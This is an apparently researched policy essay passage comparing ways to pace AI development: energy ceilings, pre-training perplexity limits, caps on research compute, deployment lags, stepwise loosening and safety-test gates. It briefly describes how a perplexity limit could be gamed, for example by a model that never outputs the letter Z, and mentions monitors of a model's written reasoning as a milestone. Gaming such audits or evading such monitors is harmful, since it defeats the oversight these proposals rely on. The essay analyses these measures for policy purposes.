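Gaming a limit on pre-training perplexity could be very simple. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary English would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would easily catch that trick but might struggle with subtler ones. If a lab started training its models to predict several tokens at once, for example, nobody could be sure whether it was cheating or had found a better method.

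Comparing labs fairly is an easier problem. Davidmanheim (2026) writes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a paragraph equally well, each with a total loss of 91. If one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.91 and 0.70, and only the second seems to have reached Pachocki's range. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the difference.

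### What each kind of limit stores up

Under an energy ceiling, a lab can use each gain in efficiency to build a better model. A capability limit removes that incentive for a lab that has already reached the limit. The lab could still use a better method to make an equally good model more cheaply, and it might keep looking for methods to use once the limit rises.

A capability limit could therefore store up far more progress than an energy ceiling. In the earlier model, freezing power for three years holds back a factor of 8 in effective compute, or about one year's progress. Freezing capability for three years could hold back the full three years' progress, a factor of 593, if labs kept building data centres and improving their methods. That figure is an upper bound, because labs would probably do less of both without better models to sell. A limit on perplexity alone would also store up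 less, since labs could still improve their models after pretraining.

Larsen and colleagues add that unused algorithms are easy to steal, and that a lab breaking the agreement could catch up very quickly. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, prefers limits on compute for the same reason. But Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that nearly every way of slowing AI leaves something unused.

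Instead of limiting energy, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each company spend at most 15% of its compute on making AI more capable and use the rest for customers, safety research and monitoring. They estimate, very roughly, that starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Unlike an energy ceiling, this cap would let data centres keep growing. In their example of a lab today, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, so a lab that returned to that share after the cap was lifted could immediately more than quadruple its compute for that research.

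Another alternative is a deployment lag, which makes a lab wait before using a new model to help develop the next one. Amodei proposed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If a lab finished a new model every six months, 14 days would be 8% of the time between models and 90 days would be about half.

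| Limit | What labs can still improve | What piles up |
|---|---|---|
| Energy ceiling | Algorithms, chips and the models that use them | Money, sites and perhaps chips without power |
| Perplexity limit | Later stages of training | Pretraining algorithms and compute |
| Cap on research compute | Models, but more slowly | Machines that could switch to research |
| Deployment lag | Models, with older AI doing the research | Finished models waiting for use |

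elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would ideally combine a cap on research compute with a lag. The cap slows research immediately, and the lag keeps working in the long run.

Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit, because it would slow AI for a while, and labs might lift it only gradually or not at all. They would like the limit much more if it also restricted the search for better pretraining algorithms. That would slow the growth of the overhang, but auditors would then have to monitor ideas and small experiments as well as large training runs. Auditors could easily miss something important, since the Transformer took only eight chips to develop.

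### Raising a limit in steps

A government can prevent a jump by raising a limit gradually. Suppose that after a three-year freeze it lets AI data centres increase their power by 25% each quarter, or about 2.4-fold a year. In the earlier model, effective compute would then grow only 9% faster than normal on a logarithmic scale, but the industry would take about ten years to reach the level it would have had without the freeze. Larger steps would shorten that time but bring back some of the jump.

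The schedule works only if the government sticks to it. Labs facing another decade of restraint would lobby for bigger increases in permitted power, especially if a foreign rival was catching up. They would also prepare for each increase and could turn it into more compute within weeks, so keeping the increases small matters more than making them a surprise.

### Tying each step to a safety test

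Pachocki would have labs wait at each limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One suggested milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Unlike New York's study, this condition would tie the end of a limit to the danger itself.

A limit on capability depends on a test that people can trust. Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or is likely to find out soon. If so, a test applied honestly could keep the limit in place for many years while commercial pressure to weaken it grew. Someone independent would also have to decide whether a lab had passed, because a lab that judged its own safeguards would have a reason to pass itself. Pachocki does not say who would decide.

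A single test could also cause the jump it was meant to prevent if passing it removed the limit entirely. All the capability gains that the limit had held back would then arrive at once, under safeguards that researchers had tested only on weaker models. A series of tests avoids this if each one permits only a modest increase in capability. The federal moratorium bill is weaker because it would require approval before an AI product's release but would not stop a lab from training a much stronger model and using it privately.

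### Thresholds that lose their force

A threshold in megawatts permits more computing every year as chips improve. A site at the New York legislature's threshold of 20 MW could perform about 10²⁶ operations in 100 days with NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips, by the formula in the first section. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so a lab could train a model of that size there in about ten weeks, or in about four at a site just under the 50 MW in Hochul's order. NVIDIA's figures are optimistic, but even if the chips ran at half that speed, neither threshold would keep a lab from training a model that led the field in 2025.

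Limits on training compute have the same weakness, because better algorithms get more capability from each operation. To hold capability constant, a regulator would have to lower the limit as fast as efficiency rose. The table starts from a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Limit after one year | Limit after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7× | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 3× | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
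| 10× | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²³ |

The right limit after three years differs 200-fold between the top and bottom rows, and researchers can't yet rule out either row's growth rate. A regulator who assumed 1.7-fold growth when the true rate was tenfold would permit models far beyond the intended level. Scale-dependent innovations would lessen the problem because they help small training runs less than large ones.

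Enforcement gets harder as the limit falls. A single rack of 72 GB300 chips could perform 10²³ operations in under three weeks at 35% utilisation. Inspectors can find a gigawatt data centre from its power lines, but they would need records of chip sales or reports from cloud companies to find one rack.

Regulators could instead revise the limit whenever tests showed that smaller training runs had reached the level they were worried about. They would have to test many models from many developers, and they would learn of each breach only after it had happened. A perplexity limit would adjust automatically to better pretraining, but not to better reinforcement learning. On Ivanov's figures, models at the same perplexity score about seven points higher each year, so even that limit would have to get stricter over time, and labs could no longer train models that the rules had allowed a year earlier.
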